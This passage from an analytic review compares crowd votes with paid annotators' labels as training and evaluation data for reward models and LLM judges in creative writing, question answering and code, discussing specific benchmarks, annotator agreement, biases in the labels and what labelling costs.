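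To address this, the researchers reversed the edits that the patient's records didn't support, then trained on what remained. A language model identified these edits by splitting each revision into the smallest changes that had a single purpose and checking each one against the records. This kept much of the gain in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on raw edits. With the unsupported edits reversed, the trained model's summary was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine of the ten cases.

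The researchers also tried reversing edits that seemed to reflect one clinician's personal style. This worked less well, perhaps because the language model's labels were poor. Its labels matched the experts' on only 13 of 25 edits for whether a change was personal, compared with 78% of 150 edits for whether the records supported it, in the test on one model's drafts. Some edits it labeled personal were probably useful to everyone.

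The edits in this experiment were much heavier than many real ones. Editing lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, so most of the text in the revisions was new. A doctor who changes two lines of a note would add fewer unsupported facts, so imitation might do less harm. The 46% estimate shows that the problem is common in real notes, but it doesn't measure how much damage the problem would do in training.

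The same filter would need to change for fiction. In the bus stop example, the prompt doesn't mention that Tom had missed two buses, so a strict filter would reverse the edit and train the model on the phrase the editor had rejected, about his heavy heart. Fiction can invent such details, so the edit should stay. In a biography, the new sentence would be a false claim unless the editor knew it to be true, and deleting both endings would be safer than restoring the old one. Code raises a similar problem when a programmer replaces a standard function with one from a private library that the model has never seen. Developers could keep such an edit if they also gave the model the library's documentation, since the correction would then follow from the input.

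## What paid annotators add, and what they cost

A researcher who pays annotators can choose them, show each one both texts in random order, and keep them from seeing anyone else's judgments. This deals with exposure and herding, the two main problems with votes. But the researcher has to decide whose taste the labels should represent, and paid annotators also make errors.

### WritingPreferenceBench

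*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a commissioned counterpart to LitBench's test set. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs in eight genres, from fiction and poetry to functional documents such as meeting minutes. Two writing instructors outlined the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into prompts. All the texts came from 20 language models, which each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for poor grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt, so that the remaining responses would differ mostly in style and originality.

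The researchers hired 11 annotators through a professional service, four for English and seven for Chinese. The annotators first passed a test in which they critiqued sample texts. They then trained for eight hours, partly by discussing their disagreements over 50 practice examples. They scored each response from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit for publication, 2 competent but predictable, 1 formulaic, and 0 off-topic or fundamentally flawed.

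A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ greatly. The agreement rule is weak, because two of three people always agree unless someone gives both texts the same score. Suppose three experts score one poem 3, 3 and 1, and another 1, 1 and 2. If the researchers compared average scores, the gap is one point and the pair qualifies, even though the third expert preferred the other poem. The researchers measured agreement at the end of the training, but they give no figure for it in their description of the method.

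The pairs are also less closely matched for length than the researchers claim. Chosen English responses average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. The medians are much closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long chosen responses account for much of the difference. Still, the averages could not differ by 73% if every chosen response were at most 20% longer than the rejected one in its pair. Ying and colleagues interpret the wide range of lengths among chosen responses as a sign of creativity. A baseline that always picked the longer response would help show whether length influenced the annotators.

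Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, agreed with 52.7% of the labels on average, and 14 LLM judges agreed with 53.9%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning first agreed with about 65%, averaged in the same way as the standard models. The headline figure of 81.8% is the English score of the best of the three. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%.

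Ying and colleagues' results are weak evidence for their suggestion that judging style may require explicit reasoning. Two of the reasoning models, from the same series and of the same size, scored 56.8% and 81.8% in English. LLM judges that reason at length did no better than other LLM judges, and in LitBench, written reasoning lowered accuracy.

The averages also don't show that some models did fairly well. One LLM judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7% in English, far above chance for 1,200 pairs. Two of the standard reward models, with 7 billion and 27 billion parameters, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

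### Votes and hired judges on the same texts

A reward model that predicts Reddit votes well may still fail to predict hired readers' preferences, as LitBench's crowd study showed. Researchers need both votes and paid annotators' labels for the same texts to find out how much of this mismatch comes from the judges' tastes, the kind of text or a confounder in the votes, but few have collected both.

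The most direct comparison concerns factual answers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of answers from r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians, one highly upvoted and one with fewer upvotes. Averaged across the fields, experts preferred the answer with more upvotes 62.4% of the time. The rate was 80% in history and 40% in technology and computing, but the 40% figure comes from one expert who agreed with the votes on 4 of 10 pairs. With only 65 pairs in all, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 75%.

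The experts also disagreed with each other. In the four fields with more than one expert, their kappa was between 0.40 and 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answer wins half the time, a kappa of 0.5 means two experts agree on 75% of pairs. If their errors are also independent, one expert matches the experts' shared view on about 85% of pairs, and the votes match it on about 68%. So noise in the expert labels causes some of the gap between votes and experts.

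These figures help explain why agreement with one kind of label may not carry over to another. Suppose a reward model matches the votes on 78% of pairs, as LitBench's did, and the votes match an expert on 62.4%. If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, the model matches the expert on

$$0.78 \times 0.624 + 0.22 \times 0.376 = 0.57$$

of the pairs. The second term covers pairs on which the model and the expert both disagree with the votes, and therefore agree with each other. If the model has mainly learned what voters and the expert have in common, the figure could be as high as 84%. If it has mainly learned what they don't, it could be as low as 40%. The 78% alone can't tell us which is the case.

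Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on the votes on 905,000 Stack Exchange posts. They tested it on commissioned labels from the WebGPT project, whose annotators chose between two answers and could consult supporting documents. The model agreed with the annotators 51.1% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would have agreed with them 56.7% of the time. StackLLaMA, a reward model with 7 billion parameters also trained on Stack Exchange, scored 56.1%. OpenAssistant's reward model scored 76.5%, but its training data included WebGPT comparisons.

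Besides the votes, gaps in the training data were probably a problem. Training on votes alone gives a model no examples of off-topic answers or answers written by a language model, and Rosset and colleagues found that a model trained this way gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. After they added training pairs with both kinds of answer and switched to a model with 7 billion parameters, agreement rose to 59.9%. That is still poor, though close to the 62.8% that Alibaba's comparable Stack Exchange model reached on people's choices between chatbot answers.

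No published study seems to have had hired readers judge the same human-written stories that Reddit users voted on. The 46 crowd workers in the LitBench study compared model-written stories that had never been on Reddit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model was trained to write stories using different reward models, but the final judge was another language model, trained on Reddit votes. The researchers caution that this is not the same as having people judge the stories.

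### Hired judgments of code

One direct comparison for code is *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which METR's hired maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that projects had already merged. Part of this disagreement comes from the form of the question, since the maintainers could only accept a change or request further work. On average, they rated these changes as about 90% of the way to a mergeable version. In a live project, a reviewer can ask for the remaining work and then merge, but when a hired reviewer judges one fixed version, the same opinion is recorded as a rejection.

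METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality. They reviewed patches by five language models for 95 issues from three projects. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rates on automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

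*SecProbe* (2026) describes a cheaper arrangement in which experts review only the difficult cases. For each of 353 security tasks, LLM judges gave a patch two ratings. Experts reviewed the 41 patches whose ratings differed by more than 20 points and judged 29 of them incomplete. Of 100 patches that had passed the tests, an expert judged 8 incomplete, but the true share may be higher because experts didn't review patches whose ratings were closer.

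Some of what maintainers ask for can be written as tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) has 303 tasks from 75 repositories, with separate tests for requirements that reviewers raised, such as compatibility. Many agent patches that completed the task still violated these requirements. Such tests preserve part of a maintainer's judgment without hiring the maintainer again, but they can't cover an objection like "this design will be hard to maintain".

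### Which readers to hire

Hiring experts instead of lay judges can reverse a preference label. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 82.7% of experts preferred human writing to a prompted language model's output, but only 44.0% of lay judges did. The lay judges often praised text that flowed well and was easy to follow, while the experts looked for precise observations about a character's motives and relationships. A reward model trained on the lay judges' majority verdicts would learn to score the language model's output above the human writing that most experts preferred.

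*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found a similar split between 28 readers trained in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The odds ratios imply that, on writing quality, the trained readers chose the human excerpt over the prompted model's about 73% of the time, while the general readers chose the model's about 57% of the time. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own. When the researchers trained the model on each author's books, the trained readers preferred its text in 58% of comparisons and the general readers in 70%.

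With the prompted models, the general readers hardly agreed with each other on writing quality, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. If all pairs are equally hard, errors are independent and each text wins half the time, a single general reader matches the general group's shared view about 64% of the time, and a majority of three matches it 71% of the time. A single trained reader matches the trained group's view 82% of the time. A majority vote of about nine general readers would be as consistent, but it might consistently favor the text the trained readers reject.

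Studies of AI fiction have reached conflicting conclusions, perhaps partly because they used different readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists six earlier comparisons of AI and human stories. The AI stories did better in both studies with average readers, and the human stories did better in both with literary experts. But the human writers also ranged from average to professional, so the readers were not the only difference between the studies.

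Even people who write jokes for a living often disagree about which ones are funny. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement coefficients, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.12 for crowd ratings of how funny 10,000 texts were, and 0.40 for seven joke writers who rated 80 texts.

### Faults in commissioned labels

Paid judges can be influenced by the order in which they see texts. In Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman's experiment, paid workers favoured answers near the top of the page. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) balanced the order of the two stories across 500 comparisons, so a general preference for the first story could not favour either model. An individual label can still be wrong because one story came first.

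They also compared win rates for their model's longer and shorter stories, found no significant difference, and concluded that length had not biased the annotators. The test was not sensitive enough for such a firm conclusion. If the 500 stories were split evenly into long and short, a difference of less than about nine percentage points would not have been significant.

Fatigue is harder to detect. METR's maintainers reviewed several patches for the same issue in successive rounds, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of almost six percentage points in acceptance per round. It also measures the effect of seeing the same issue repeatedly, which isn't quite the same as fatigue.

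Annotators may read too fast. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports that its annotators, mostly computer science students, took about two minutes to compare each pair of paragraph-long answers to questions from r/explainlikeimfive. They found the length challenging and often didn't know enough about the topic to tell whether an answer was correct. Xu and colleagues' experts spent 15 to 30 minutes per question, much of it presumably on the written justification. A fixed fee per question also gives annotators a reason to hurry. At $3.25 per question, these experts earned $13 an hour if they took 15 minutes and $6.50 an hour if they took 30.

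Instructions also shape the labels, sometimes in ways that researchers don't intend. Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) built *Beemo*, a benchmark of edited model text. They told expert editors to change 20 to 40% of each response, but the editors changed 70% on average, and some said that rewriting a whole section could work better than repairing parts of it. Editors could also skip responses that needed no changes or too many, and the researchers discarded those. The benchmark therefore lacks the best and worst drafts, much as LitBench lacks low-scoring stories.

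A scoring guide can direct annotators' attention to whatever is easy to put into words. Spangher and colleagues had a language model apply up to 144 written criteria to stories from r/WritingPrompts. The combined criteria predicted high vote totals with an AUC of 0.665. A model trained directly on the texts and votes reached about 0.74, even after the researchers corrected for features unrelated to quality. The result may not hold for people, since a language model applied the criteria, but it suggests that annotators who follow a scoring guide closely could miss some of what readers enjoy. Training annotators together until they agree might make this worse, and their high agreement would partly reflect the training.

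Paid annotations can also include a language model's judgments. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators independently assessed each pair of creative texts, and Gemini-3-Flash then merged their comments and resolved conflicts, so the final record can contain a judgment that none of the three made. Annotators who work from home can also ask a chatbot which story is better, which would save a lot of time for anyone paid per item but leave the researcher paying human rates for an LLM's judgment.

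### How the two kinds of label compare

| | Found labels | Commissioned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Unequal for votes, and outsiders seldom know it | Every judge gets both texts |
| Independence | Voters often see the current score | Judges usually work alone, though often after shared training |
| Expertise | Unknown for most voters, often high for maintainers and professional writers | Researchers can test for it |
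| Motive | To enjoy a story or get work done | To earn money and follow the instructions |
| Sample | Whoever uses the site or tool | Whoever takes the job, sometimes only a handful of people |
| Volume | Up to hundreds of millions of judgments | Usually hundreds or thousands of pairs |

Found judgments far outnumber paid ones. Spangher and colleagues collected 317 million found judgments on 2.8 million texts. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), expert screenwriters compared 500 pairs of stories and explained each choice. WritingPreferenceBench has 1,800 pairs, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of them as its test of creative writing. If the four English annotators share an unusual taste, it also affects any work that reuses their labels.

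Researchers can pay annotators to label any text, including two drafts that a model has just written. Votes exist only for what people chose to post, and merges only for changes that someone submitted.

### What 43,827 comparisons would cost

Using votes instead of paid readers to label LitBench's 43,827 training pairs could save about $73,000 in wages with one reader per pair, or about $219,000 with three. This assumes that a typical story has 550 words, that readers get through 220 words a minute, and that they earn $20 an hour, the average rate that Artemova and colleagues paid their editors. At that speed, one person would need 5 minutes to read a pair and about 3,650 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to read the whole set.

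This is a low estimate, because it allows no time for rereading, thinking or explaining a choice. If one reader spent 15 minutes on each pair, the fastest pace among Xu and colleagues' experts, a single set of labels would cost about $219,000, the same as three quick readings. If the researchers discarded a third of the pairs because readers disagreed, they would have to commission 50% more pairs to end up with 43,827, which would raise the cost of three quick readings to about $329,000. Eight hours of training, as for WritingPreferenceBench, would add $160 per person at the same rate. These figures exclude any payment for managers or the hiring platform.

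But a developer may need far fewer paid labels. At $4 a paragraph, the 1,000 LAMP pairs used to train a fairly successful reward model cost about $4,000 in fees.

A small paid study could also supply the missing comparison between hired readers' preferences and votes on fiction. About 385 randomly chosen LitBench pairs would be enough to estimate how often the two agree, to within five percentage points. With three readers per pair and five minutes per reading, the study would take about 96 hours of reading and cost just over $1,900.
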